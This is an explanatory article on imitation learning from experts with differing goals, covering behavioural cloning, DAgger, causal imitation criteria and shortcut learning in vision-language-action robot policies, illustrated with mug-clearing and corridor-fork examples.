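# Imitation learning from experts with different goals: training policies and testing them under distribution shift

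## Imitation learning and the ways deployment can differ from the demonstrations

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a skill by copying recorded behaviour. It suits tasks that people can do more easily than they can specify. For example, someone can guide a robot arm to a mug without knowing how to write a reward function, the numerical score from which a program could learn the same movement by trial and error. The expert is the source of the recorded behaviour, most often a person who steers the robot by remote control. Santana (2025) also counts scripted controllers and previously trained policies as experts in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*.

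A demonstration is a recording of one run, stored as a sequence of observations, each with the action the expert took. Training on a set of demonstrations produces a policy, a rule (usually a neural network) that maps what the robot observes to an action or to a probability for each available action. The data include the expert's actions, but they include the expert's goal only if someone wrote it down.

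### Experts who differ in goal, context and skill

Suppose a company wants a household robot to clear mugs from a kitchen table, and asks three people to steer the arm. Ines puts every mug in the dishwasher. Tom hangs every mug on a rack by the sink. Karl also tries to put the mugs in the dishwasher, but he closes the gripper too late and drops about one in five. Tom differs from Ines in his goal, the outcome he is trying to bring about, while Karl has the same goal as Ines but is less skilled.

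Context covers the other circumstances of a demonstration: the kitchen, the camera position, the weight of the mugs and what the expert knew. Tom, standing in the room, can see a mug behind the kettle that the robot's camera misses. In *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) describe a similar chore in which a robot must find a cup, wash it and put it away. They point out that recognising an unfamiliar cup is not enough to determine how to grip it, and that a motion one arm can make may be impossible for another. When several such things change at once, it is hard to tell which of them the robot has to adapt to.

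The three differences need different treatment. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines the expert as one or more proficient agents collectively and describes methods that reduce the influence of poor demonstrations. Those methods are sensible for Karl's runs, but using them on Tom's would be a mistake. An algorithm that assumes every mug goes in the dishwasher would treat Tom's runs as errors, and discounting them would remove a goal that some households have. When the context differs, the policy has to adjust its motion to the kitchen while keeping the goal fixed.

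### Behavioural cloning

The simplest training method, behavioural cloning (BC), treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning: given the observation, predict the expert's action. For M recorded pairs of an observation s and an action a, the loss is

L(π) = −(1/M) Σⱼ log π(aⱼ | sⱼ)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy assigns to action a after observation s. A recorded action with probability 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, one with probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6, so confident mistakes cost the most. Santana derives the formula from maximum likelihood: multiply the probabilities of all the recorded actions, take the logarithm to turn the product into a sum, and flip the sign. The derivation treats the pairs as independent draws, although consecutive steps of one run plainly depend on each other. For continuous actions, such as joint velocities,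 practitioners often minimise the squared distance between the predicted and the recorded action instead.

With a mixed pool of experts, the policy that minimises the loss is a compromise between them. Suppose Ines and Tom contribute the same number of demonstrations, and both routes start from the same view of a freshly gripped mug. Under the log loss, the best policy that isn't given the goal assigns each route a probability of one half. Under squared error, the best single prediction is the average of the two motions, which moves the mug towards the gap between the dishwasher and the rack.

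A low loss can limit how far the learned policy falls short of the expert. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved a bound for a deterministic expert whose policy is among the candidates that training searches over. If the total reward for a run lies between 0 and R, then with probability at least 1 − δ the learned policy's expected reward is at most 8R·log(2|Π|/δ)/n below the expert's, where n is the number of demonstrations and |Π| the number of candidate policies. With R = 1, a million candidates and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 140/n, or 0.14 after a thousand demonstrations. The length of the run does not appear in the bound.

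The theorem compares the policy with the expert in the environment where the expert recorded the data, so it does not cover any other kitchen. It also does not assume that the expert performs well, so a policy that copies Karl faithfully will drop mugs as he does. The guarantee weakens to a rate of 1/√n when the expert's choices are partly random, and a pool of experts with unrecorded goals looks random to a learner that receives only the camera image. The loss also does not show which features of the image the policy relies on. These may include spurious cues, which predict the expert's action in the data without determining the right one. Traces that the expert's own earlier actions leave in the observations are one example.

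### Two alternatives: a discriminator and an inferred reward

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced GAIL, which trains two networks against each other. A discriminator D receives an observation and an action and outputs the probability that the pair came from the expert. It is trained to increase log D on expert pairs and log(1 − D) on pairs from the policy. (The original paper labels the two classes the other way round.) The policy acts in the environment and learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward that rises with D's output. On a simulated humanoid, GAIL matched the expert at every dataset size, while BC never passed 60% of expert performance, though BC needed fewer demonstrations on a simple reaching task. GAIL also used about as many environment steps as reinforcement learning had needed to create the expert. Because GAIL matches the expert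 data as a whole, a policy that perfectly matched pooled demonstrations from Ines and Tom would reproduce their mixture of destinations, whichever one the user wanted.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for the reward that the expert's behaviour serves. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe this as asking why an expert acts, rather than how. One common version searches for a cost function under which the expert does well and other policies do badly, then uses reinforcement learning to find a policy for that cost. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who formulated the problem in 2000, on the reward as often "a much more parsimonious description of behavior" than a policy. A reward can also transfer to new settings. The goal of putting mugs in the dishwasher still applies in a kitchen where every arm movement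 has to change. But several rewards can explain the same behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore treats a wrong reward as acceptable if it leads to the same result as the true one in its intended use.

### Compounding error and DAgger

A robot's actions affect what it observes next. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) treat this feedback loop as basic to the whole field. In BC, the loop means that one error can lead to more. Suppose the policy errs with probability 0.01 at each step while it is in situations the expert visited, but after one error it enters unfamiliar situations and gets every later step wrong. The table compares its expected number of wrong steps with that of a policy that recovers immediately.

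| Steps in the run | Wrong steps, immediate recovery | Wrong steps, no recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 37.2 |

In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show that a policy with error rate ε on the expert's situations can incur an extra loss of up to T²ε over T steps. In some problems the extra loss does grow quadratically, so doubling the length of a short run roughly quadruples it.

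Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. Training starts with BC on expert demonstrations. The learned policy then controls the system, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The policy trains again on all the data collected so far, and the cycle repeats. In early rounds the expert may take over at randomly chosen steps to keep a bad policy from filling the dataset with useless situations. If the expert can recover from any single mistake at a cost of at most u, the extra cost grows as uTε instead of T²ε, where ε is now the error rate in the situations encountered during training.

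Two video games show what the labels add. In a kart race, Ross and colleagues found that more laps by the human expert did not improve BC, because the laps were nearly all alike and none showed how to recover from the edge of the track. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each with one lap of about a thousand data points, the policy never fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., the BC policy kept getting stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program with access to the game's internal state, always jumped well before reaching them, so its demonstrations contained no examples of getting unstuck.

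DAgger needs an expert who is available during training and has the right goal. If Ines and Tom share the labelling, they will give contradictory corrections to the same half-finished motion unless somebody records which destination the robot was meant to reach.

Later theory has changed the view of when the expert's extra labour is needed. The calculation above fixes the error rate per step. Foster and colleagues showed that, under the conditions of their theorem, when one network handles all time steps, more demonstrations reduce the chance that the policy departs from the expert at any point in a run, regardless of its length. In their tests on a simulated walker and an Atari game, the gap to the expert stayed the same or shrank slightly as runs got longer. They also proved that in this setting no method with access to the expert during training can improve on BC in every case.

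Continuous actions bring the problem back, because a policy can only approximate the expert's action. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) constructed systems in which disturbances die out by themselves and the expert is smooth and deterministic, but every smooth, deterministic imitator makes larger errors in execution than on expert data, by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the run. In their proof, the learner cannot tell from its data which of two possible systems it is in, and copying the expert well in one means destabilising the other. This is a worst case, so it does not contradict the walker result.

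Some defences take less effort than DAgger. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that predicting several actions at a time and executing them without feedback prevents errors from growing exponentially when the system is stable by itself. When it isn't, adding random noise to the expert's actions during data collection can prevent this growth, because the expert then has to demonstrate small recoveries. On a simulated running robot, BC with enough noise performed as well as methods that query the expert repeatedly. Repeated queries therefore look less essential for this problem than they did in 2010.

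### Three kinds of shift

All of the results so far concern what happens when the policy acts in place of the expert, with the kitchen and the goals held fixed. That change is one kind of distribution shift, which means any difference between training data and use. Two other kinds can occur even if the policy never makes compounding errors.

Policy-induced shift is the kind that DAgger addresses. The robot clears the same mugs in the same kitchen for Ines, but it bumps a mug sideways and sees a view that isn't in any demonstration. This is covariate shift, because the policy encounters different situations while the right action in each situation stays the same.

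Context shift comes from changes in the environment, such as moving the robot to another home, raising the camera by ten centimetres, or using heavier mugs. Some changes, such as new wallpaper, don't affect the correct action, but others do, as when a heavier mug needs a firmer grip. DAgger helps with context shift only if the training runs take place in the new environment.

Goal shift is a change in how often each goal occurs, or in which goals go with which surroundings. Suppose 80% of the demonstrations end at the dishwasher and 20% at the rack. A policy that cannot observe the goal, and picks destinations in those proportions, satisfies 68% of requests while the proportions hold. If they reverse, the correct destination after the same image is usually the rack instead of the dishwasher, and the policy satisfies 32% of requests.

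Even a policy that receives the goal can fail when deployment pairs goals with different surroundings than the demonstrations did. Suppose the robot has a button for each destination, but the company recorded Ines only in a kitchen with a blue counter and Tom only in one with a white counter. A policy that follows the button and a policy that uses only the counter's colour both predict every recorded destination correctly. If half of the users' requests then combine a destination with the other counter colour, the policy that uses colour takes half of the mugs to the wrong place.

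Developers usually check a policy by measuring its loss on demonstrations held out from training, but this doesn't reveal any of these shifts. An expert controlled the held-out runs, so they contain none of the situations that the policy's own mistakes produce. They also come from the same kitchens and cameras as the training runs, and have the same mix of goals in the same pairings. In the button example, both policies have zero held-out error. Even a well-predicted action may not have the intended physical result. Gao and colleagues note that a gripper can close without securing the cup.

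### Vision-language-action models

This problem now arises at large scale in vision-language-action models (VLAs), robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output actions. Developers start with a vision-language model, a network pretrained on large collections of images and text, and then train it on robot demonstrations. OpenVLA, a VLA that Gao and colleagues describe, combines two pretrained visual encoders, one that supplies detailed local features and one that links images to language. Pretraining helps the model connect the word "mug" to an object in view, but the model still needs robot data to learn a feasible grasp.

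With many demonstrators, an instruction replaces the button. Each run comes with a sentence such as "put the mug in the dishwasher", and behavioural cloning now minimises the mean of −log π(a | s, g), where g is the instruction. Ines's and Tom's demonstrations no longer contradict each other, because the same image can lead to different actions when the instructions differ. But a vague instruction such as "put the mug away" fits both of their goals, so the ambiguity remains. And if every kitchen in the data appears with only one instruction, the image alone is enough to predict the action, so a VLA that ignores the instruction can reach the same training loss as one that follows it.

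## Deciding whether the demonstrations reveal what each expert wanted

Before choosing a training method, a developer has to find out whether the demonstrations reveal each expert's goal. Someone may have written the goal down, or it may be clear from the behaviour, as when a run ends with a mug on the rack. But even if the goal is obvious by the end of a recording, the robot may have to act before it has any evidence of what the user wants, so the developer has to check both the recordings and the robot's inputs.

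### A fork with two exits

Suppose experts steer a delivery cart down a corridor that ends in a fork, and a company records 1,000 runs. The expert wants the left exit in 500 runs and the right exit in the other 500, but nobody records the goal, and the camera image at the fork is the same every time. As with Ines's and Tom's mugs, BC gives each direction a probability of one half, so the cart goes to the wrong exit half of the time, and it would still do so after training on a million runs recorded the same way.

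Now suppose that some corridors have green walls and others have grey walls. Of the 500 experts who wanted the left exit, 450 passed green walls, and of the 500 who wanted the right exit, 450 passed grey ones, so the colour matches the goal in 90% of runs. Using the colour lowers the mean log loss from 0.69 to 0.33, so training favours a policy that relies on it. A policy that takes the likelier action for each colour is right in 90% of runs like those in the data, 50% of runs in a building where colour and goal are independent, and 10% of runs in a building where the correlation is reversed.

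A goal label helps if the colour and the label sometimes disagree in the data. If they agree in 90% of the 1,000 runs, "follow the colour" gets 100 runs wrong and "follow the label" gets none wrong, so the loss favours following the label. If they always agree, as with the buttons and counter colours in the kitchen, the two rules have the same loss, and which one the policy learns depends on the network and the details of training.

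An analyst could add missing labels afterwards by checking which exit each cart took, provided the experts got where they wanted to go. If the left exit was blocked and an expert took the right-hand one instead, the label would be wrong. Latent-intention methods automate this kind of labelling when goals have no obvious sign, and a robot can also update its estimate of the goal during a run. Neither approach helps when a cart reaches the fork with no evidence about its current user.

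### When the learner sees less than the expert

An unrecorded goal is one case of a wider problem, in which the expert reacts to something the learner can't see. In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) worked out when imitation is still possible. They start from a causal diagram, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends directly on the first. The variables include the expert's action and a reward that the learner never observes. They call the expert's performance imitable if the learner can use the observed data to compute a policy that earns the same distribution of rewards as the expert in every environment that fits the diagram.

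Their test, the π-backdoor criterion, has three steps:

1. Delete every arrow that leaves the action.
2. Choose a set Z of variables that the policy may use as inputs.
3. Check whether Z blocks every remaining path between the action and the reward.

A path can run along arrows in either direction. Including a variable from the path in Z blocks the path, unless two arrows on the path point into that variable. A variable with two such arrows blocks the path unless Z includes it or something it influences. If some set Z passes, a policy that copies the expert's action frequencies given Z earns what the expert earns. If no set passes, the diagram alone cannot guarantee imitation by any method. Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash (2023) showed in *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* that it is enough to check the set of all permitted inputs that directly or indirectly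 influence the action or the reward. If that set fails, all others fail too.

Zhang and colleagues give an example where imitation fails, using drone footage of a highway. The footage shows the cars' positions and speeds but not the tail light of the car in front. The tail light affects both the driver's action and whether that action was a good one, so the path from action to tail light to reward stays open. In a version with only yes-or-no variables, the expert always earns a reward of 1. Given what the drone recorded, the expert's action looks like a coin toss, and a policy that chooses actions that way earns 0.5 on average.

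The graph passes if it has no arrow from the tail light to the reward. Drivers may still react to the light, but it doesn't affect how good their action is, so cloning from positions and speeds works. The graph also passes if it has no arrow from the light to the action. Jamshidi and colleagues describe a driver who adjusts to a speed limit that is missing from the data, which makes imitation impossible. Imitation becomes possible with automatic cruise control, because the driver's actions no longer depend on the limit.

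At the fork, the goal influences both the expert's turn and the reward, so the graph fails the test. Adding the wall colour doesn't block the path through the goal, but recording the goal and giving it to the policy does. The graph would also pass without a goal label if both exits led to the same car park and the experts chose between them out of habit. A policy that went left half of the time would then do as well as the experts.

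Extra inputs can make imitation worse. Zhang and colleagues tested a modified highway example in which the data also show whether a car in the left lane brakes. That car reacts to the hidden tail light and to the weather, and the weather also affects the reward. Because the tail light and the weather both influence the car's braking, using the braking as an input creates a statistical association between them (collider bias). A policy that used only the speed of the car in front almost reproduced the expert's reward distribution, with a total difference in probability of 0.0018. Adding the left-lane car's braking raised the difference to 0.29.

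Even when the graph alone does not guarantee that imitation is possible, the probabilities in a particular dataset may allow it. In such cases Zhang and colleagues look for an observed variable that carries all of the action's influence on the reward, and solve for a policy that reproduces that variable's distribution. This does not work for the fork, where the reward depends on the goal as well as the exit, because a policy can match the share of runs that end at each exit and still send users to the wrong ones. Knowing that a dependence disappears in certain situations can also help. In heavy traffic, for instance, a driver's speed no longer depends on the speed limit. Jamshidi and colleagues proved that taking such exceptions into account makes it NP-hard to decide whether imitation is possible, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

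The criterion compares the learner with the expert in the same environment. When the goal is recorded, the fork example meets the criterion whether or not the policy also receives the wall colour. But if the goal and the wall colour always matched in the data, a network that receives both may still use the colour. Meeting the criterion therefore doesn't guarantee that the cart will take the right branch in a building with different walls.

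### Averaging over the hidden context

Bo and Ghassami (2026), in *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*, deal with changes of this kind directly. In their model the expert's action depends on an observed state s and on a hidden context u from the step before, which may be a physical quantity such as road friction or something in the expert's mind. Let π_E(s, u) be the action the expert takes, and let 1[...] equal 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. BC that sees only the state estimates

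P(a | s) = Σᵤ 1[π_E(s, u) = a] · P(u | s)

while Bo and Ghassami's target is

P(a | do(s)) = Σᵤ 1[π_E(s, u) = a] · P(u)

and in both cases the policy takes the action with the highest probability. The notation do(s) means that somebody sets the state to s without touching the context. BC weights each context by how often it accompanied this state in the training data. The causal target weights it by how common it is overall.

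At the fork, the state is the wall colour and the context is the goal. After a green wall, BC gives the left exit a probability of 0.9. If all the walls were repainted green, half of the experts would still want the left exit, so the causal target gives it 0.5 and the policy has to break a tie. Whichever exit it picks, it is right half of the time, whatever the relation between colour and goal. In the original building, this is worse than BC's 90%, but BC falls to 10% when the relation reverses. If 60% of the experts wanted the left exit, the causal policy would always go left and be right 60% of the time, but users who want the right exit would never get there, because the policy gives everybody the same answer without knowing their goals.

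The causal target makes more sense when all the experts want the same thing and the hidden context only changes how to get it. Suppose a driver brakes when a weighted sum of speed and slipperiness passes a threshold. The causal target puts the average slipperiness into this rule. BC puts in the slipperiness that was typical at that speed in the training data, and the link between speed and slipperiness can change in a city where people drive differently on ice.

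The target is robust to changes in the sensors and in how the context relates to the state, provided that the expert's rule and the overall distribution of contexts stay the same. If the distribution of contexts shifts, each action probability changes by at most the sum of the absolute changes in the context probabilities, so a small shift matters only when two actions are nearly tied.

Since the learner never sees the context, it has to estimate the target from two imperfect signs of it, the previous state and a noisy measurement. Suppose the company has a speech recogniser's transcript of where each expert said they were going, and knows which door each cart came through. The recogniser makes mistakes at a fixed but unknown rate. Among the runs past green walls, the figures might look like this:

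| Runs past green walls | Transcript reads "left" | Expert went left |
|---|---|---|
| From the north door | 77% | 95% |
| From the south door | 68% | 80% |

A drop of 9 points in the transcript goes with a drop of 15 points in left turns. Over all 1,000 runs the transcript reads "left" in 50%, which is 18 points below the south-door figure. Extending the line gives 80 − 30 = 50% left turns, the correct answer for repainted walls, from data in which 90% of the experts who passed green walls went left. (At this fork one could simply count exits, but that fails when the action depends on both state and context.)

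The calculation needs every state to occur with every context. If colour and goal always agreed, all the experts on green corridors would go left from either door, and there would be no line to extend. The two signs must also carry enough information to tell the contexts apart, and their errors must be unrelated within each context. These conditions are not easy to check when the context is missing from the data.

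In Bo and Ghassami's simulations, the state, context, measurement and action each had four possible values, and there were 100 to 1,000 training examples. When they changed how the context related to the state, BC that used only the state made clearly more errors. When they changed the measurement process, BC that also used the measurement made more errors. Errors for their method, CausIL, stayed about the same in both tests.

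The researchers also used real vital signs from intensive-care patients, with blood lactate as the hidden context. The dataset doesn't include the clinicians' treatments, so they generated the expert's actions with a formula they wrote. CausIL again made fewer errors than BC under shift. One test group consisted of patients with lactate in the top 10%. Selecting them changes the overall distribution of the context, which violates a condition of the robustness argument, so the theory doesn't explain the encouraging result for that group. All of these tests measured agreement with the expert's actions rather than outcomes for the patients or simulated systems.

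### When users have a different mix of goals

Suppose the company now gives the cart two buttons, A and B, one for each exit. The experts had the same buttons, but nobody recorded which button went with each run. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues, 2021) studies this situation, in which the learner sees the context (here, the button) when it is deployed, but the expert data don't include it. The learner may practise in the environment but receives no reward.

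If half of the experts and half of the users press A, you can't tell from the recordings which button means which exit, because "A means left" and "A means right" both send half of the carts each way. Tennenholtz and colleagues define the ambiguity set as the set of deterministic policies that match the experts' overall frequencies of states and actions. They proved that every policy in this set is optimal for some reward, so the data can't rule out any of them, including one that is wrong every time.

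An uneven split can settle the question, but only if the experts pressed A as often as the users do. In that case, if 70% of the experts went left and 70% of users press A, then A must mean left. If just 30% of the experts pressed A, the same recordings fit the opposite meaning. The general theorem covers environments where the context doesn't affect what actions do and there are at least as many contexts as actions. In these environments, without information about the reward or about how common each context was among the experts, two different expert policies always fit the data equally well, and each is the best possible under one reward and the worst possible under another.

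This happened in a simulated recommender system with 100 expert runs and 20 hidden features per user. Imitation reached the optimal score when the mix of users was the same in the data and in deployment. The score fell as the two mixes moved apart, and when one was the mirror image of the other, the learner learned a catastrophic policy even though its training objective still indicated success.

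The learner is safe if the reward does not depend on the context. The expected reward is then a sum of the rewards for each state and action, weighted by how often they occur together, so any policy with the experts' frequencies earns what the experts earn. The only other requirement is that every context in deployment also occurs somewhere in the expert data. Tennenholtz and colleagues tested this on a 15-by-15 grid by leaving the layout of the walls out of the expert data and then changing how common each layout was. The agent, which could see the walls while acting, did about as well as without the change. If the reward depends slightly on the context, by at most ε either way, the loss is at most 2ε. By the theorem, every policy with matching frequencies is optimal, but after a shift there may be no such policy.

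The theorem's guarantee doesn't cover experts with different goals, because they differ in which outcomes earn a reward. It can help a robot that meets unfamiliar wall layouts, but not one that has to learn which exit people want. A reward signal during practice would help, because Tennenholtz and colleagues proved that their algorithm then converges to an optimal policy however the contexts have shifted. In simulated feeding, dressing, bathing and drinking tasks, reinforcement learning still did better with the expert data than without it. At the fork, though, a reward for reaching the right exit would amount to labeling the goal after the robot had chosen an exit.

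### How far causal methods scale

Until recently, experiments with these ideas used short tasks and few variables. The backdoor test also has a version for sequences of actions, but the set of inputs it selects can grow with every step. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) run the test on a short stretch of the task and reuse the answer as a sliding window. They prove that this is correct if influences, including hidden ones, reach back at most a fixed number of steps and the causal structure is the same at every step. They then feed the selected inputs to two existing methods, SQIL and IQ-Learn. SQIL applies reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for the expert's recorded steps and 0 for the learner's own. IQ-Learn trains a value function whose implied reward fits the expert's behaviour.

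In one test, a simulated four-legged robot crosses a maze in up to 1,000 steps while a hidden wind pushes it. The expert knows which way the robot faces. The learner gets a compass that the wind deflects, and the wind changes after training. In another test, a simulated humanoid crosses a maze in up to 2,000 steps during hidden tremors, which disturb a vibration sensor. The causal methods leave out the compass and vibration sensor, which ordinary BC uses. The table gives the percentage of successful runs.

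| Maze | Expert | BC | Causal BC | Causal SQIL | Causal IQ-Learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged, medium | 87.6 | 0.0 | 77.9 | 90.7 | 84.3 |
| Four-legged, large | 55.9 | 0.0 | 39.8 | 45.0 | 58.9 |
| Humanoid, medium | 33.8 | 5.4 | 10.4 | 24.7 | 19.1 |
| Humanoid, large | 7.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 3.0 |

Ordinary SQIL and IQ-Learn, which also used the disturbed sensors, succeeded in at most 2.4% of runs. The choice of inputs therefore mattered more than the choice of algorithm, although causal BC also suffered from compounding errors on the longer tasks. In the large humanoid maze, even the expert rarely succeeded, and the differences were too small to rank the methods.

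When the wind was the same as in the demonstrations, the ordinary methods did as well as their causal versions, and sometimes better, because the compass helped predict the expert's turns. Tests under training conditions therefore did not reveal that the ordinary methods' performance would collapse when the wind changed, just as the policy that follows wall colour looks fine in its original building.

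Tagor and colleagues also proved that a popular family of methods cannot fix this problem. These methods change how much weight each observation gets in the loss, for example to prepare for the worst mix of situations. Counting every green-walled run ten times still leaves the split among those runs at 90 to 10, so going left remains the more likely action after a green wall.

These results show that causal selection of inputs now works in simulated control tasks with a thousand steps or more. They depend on a correct causal diagram, which the researchers had because they built the environments. A company with camera images from real kitchens would have to draw its own diagram, and a missing arrow could lead it to keep a harmful input. The mazes also didn't test differing goals, because the hidden variables were physical conditions and every expert wanted to reach the goal region. Theoretical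 work on differing goals has progressed further than the experiments. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) extends the graphical condition to inverse reinforcement learning. This can produce a policy that consistently does better than the expert, but it requires knowing the form of the reward, which is information about what the expert wanted.

### What to record for each demonstration

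The graphical test needs no data, so a developer can apply it before recording anything, by drawing what the experts will react to and marking what the robot won't see. Much of what is missing is cheap to write down during a run and may be impossible to reconstruct later. For each demonstration, the developer should record:

- The goal, in the expert's words and before the run starts, with enough detail to settle every choice on the way. "Deliver the parcel" doesn't settle which exit to take.
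- The instruction or button press that the robot would receive in the same situation, and when it would arrive. A label that exists only in the recordings can't guide the cart at the fork.
- The outcome, and whether it was the one the expert wanted. This separates a blocked exit or a dropped mug from a different goal.
- Anything the expert could see or knew that the robot's sensors miss, such as a tail light or a speed limit.
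- The surroundings, including the site, the wall colour, the camera position and the sensor settings, so that the developer can count how often each goal occurs with each of them.
- Who the expert was, and whether that person chose the goal or somebody assigned it. Without this, the developer can't tell whether the mix of goals resembles what users will ask for.
- If an important circumstance can't be measured directly, at least two separate signs of it whose errors have different causes.

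## Collecting demonstrations so that goals and surroundings vary independently

A developer who has recorded goals and surroundings can count how often each goal occurs in each setting. Goals and settings are often correlated when the demonstrations come from several laboratories or demonstrators, because each source has its own room, cameras, robot and list of tasks. A policy trained on the pooled data can then recognise the source from the image and guess the goal from the source.

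### How pooling ties goals to surroundings

This can happen even if goal and surroundings are independent within every source. Suppose Ines and Tom can each work at a blue counter or a white one, and can each take the mug to the dishwasher or the rack. Ines chooses the dishwasher in 90% of her runs and the blue counter in 90%, while Tom chooses each in 10% of his. For both of them, the two choices are independent, so knowing the colour doesn't help to predict the destination in either person's data. But if the company pools equal numbers of runs, 41% combine the blue counter with the dishwasher and 41% combine the white counter with the rack, so a policy that guesses the destination from the colour is right 82% of the time.

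Real collections are more extreme. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot runs from many laboratories. They used pretrained vision networks to compare the first camera image of each run in 27 of its sub-datasets, which several well-known robot policies were trained on. The images within a sub-dataset were much more alike than those in ordinary image collections. Even DROID, a recent sub-dataset whose makers aimed for variety, was several orders of magnitude less diverse than the image collections. The sub-datasets also formed separate clusters with little overlap, while the image collections mixed together.

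The tasks hardly overlapped either. Of 182,158 distinct tasks, only 165 occurred in more than one sub-dataset, and most sub-datasets had fewer than ten tasks. When told to put a spoon on a towel, three policies trained on the collection instead picked up a can of Coke, a task from a different sub-dataset.

Some sub-datasets also have internal correlations between surroundings and task. In one from Berkeley, the background changed as people moved about, and these changes happened to coincide with changes of task. In one from Carnegie Mellon, each scene has its own tasks. A third, Language Table, also splits into clusters, but only because the lighting changed occasionally. This split is harmless because the lighting was unrelated to the task.

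### How much the surroundings reveal about the goal

Xing and colleagues measure the problem with mutual information, which is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another. The uncertainty itself is the entropy H. It is 0 bits for a variable with a single value, 1 bit for two equally likely values and 2 bits for four. Let u be a factor that determines the right action, such as the instruction, and v one that doesn't, such as the camera viewpoint. The normalised mutual information is

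Ī(u, v) = 2·I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v))

which is 0 if the factors are independent and 1 if each determines the other.

Now take two sources of equal size that share no goals and no viewpoints, and in which goal and viewpoint are independent. The value for the pooled data follows in three steps:

1. To specify a goal in the pool, you need 1 bit for the source and then whatever it takes to pick a goal within that source. On average, H(u) = 1 + (H(u₁) + H(u₂))/2, where the subscripts stand for the two sources. The same holds for v.
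2. The viewpoint identifies the source, which is worth 1 bit of information about the goal. Within the source it reveals nothing more, so I(u, v) = 1.
3. Let C = H(u₁) + H(u₂) + H(v₁) + H(v₂), the sum of the four entropies within the sources. Substituting gives Ī = 2/(2 + C/2) = 4/(C + 4).

If each source has one goal and one viewpoint, as in the example with the two buttons, C is 0 and the normalised value is 1. If each source has four equally common goals and four equally common viewpoints, each entropy is 2 bits, C is 8 and the normalised value is 1/3.

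The unnormalised information is one bit in both cases. Adding variety within the sources makes that bit a smaller part of the total uncertainty, but the viewpoint still determines which half of the goals to expect. Only overlap between the sources can remove the bit. The amount to remove grows with the number of sources, and 27 equally large sources with nothing in common would give log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits.

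Variety can still help in training. When C is 8, the viewpoint narrows eight goals to four, so the policy needs the instruction to choose among them. A policy that has learned to use the instruction this way may also follow it when the viewpoint points to a different goal, although the loss does not require it to.

Overlap is fully effective only when it is balanced. In the example with two counters each, both destinations and both colours occur in both people's data, yet the colour still provides 0.32 bits of information about the destination. Xing and colleagues' upper bound for overlapping sources would be zero here, so it fails when the shared values occur in unequal proportions.

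The distance between sources may also matter. In Open X-Embodiment, instructions from different sources are fairly similar, while the images look very different. Xing and colleagues analyse a linear policy that starts with its weights at zero and minimises squared error. The first update to each factor's weight is proportional to the covariance between that factor and the action. Moving the two sources' viewpoints t times further apart multiplies the viewpoint's covariance by about t, so the policy begins to rely on the viewpoint sooner than on the instruction. This could explain why large policies favour the image, but the calculation covers only linear policies.

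### Swapping viewpoints in simulation

Xing and colleagues tested these ideas in LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. In all ten of their tasks, the arm puts a bowl on a red plate. The tasks differ in where the bowl starts, such as in a drawer or on a shelf, and the instruction names the place. The researchers built two sources of demonstrations, each with its own bowl positions and range of camera angles, and trained policies on both together, with 200 demonstrations per task. They then tested each policy with the bowl in a position from one source and the camera at an angle from the other.

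They trained three models. Diffusion Policy takes only images as input and turns random noise into actions step by step. MiniVLA is a small VLA that they trained from scratch, and π₀ is a larger one already trained on large robot datasets. They reported the success rate on swapped pairs (OOD success) and a shortcut score, which measures how much a policy relies on the spurious cue. People watched videos of the trials and gave each a 1 if the robot carried out the task paired with the viewpoint in training, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous, and 0 if it attempted the right task, even if it failed.

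Each model had zero OOD success in some settings. Success became possible when the researchers widened the range of viewpoints within each source or moved the two ranges closer together. For the two VLAs, having more bowl positions per source also helped. It did not reduce the shortcut in Diffusion Policy, probably because that model receives no instruction that could indicate which image feature matters. The shortcut score usually improved before the success rate did, so a policy could stop doing the wrong task long before it succeeded at the right one. The researchers chose the camera angles separately for each model to find the range in which its behaviour changed, so the results show which changes help but not how much variety a real dataset needs.

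Newer policies have the same weakness. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, repeated the swap with a VLA trained by ordinary behavioural cloning. It never completed the requested task, and its shortcut score of 0.73 means it mostly carried out the task that went with the viewpoint.

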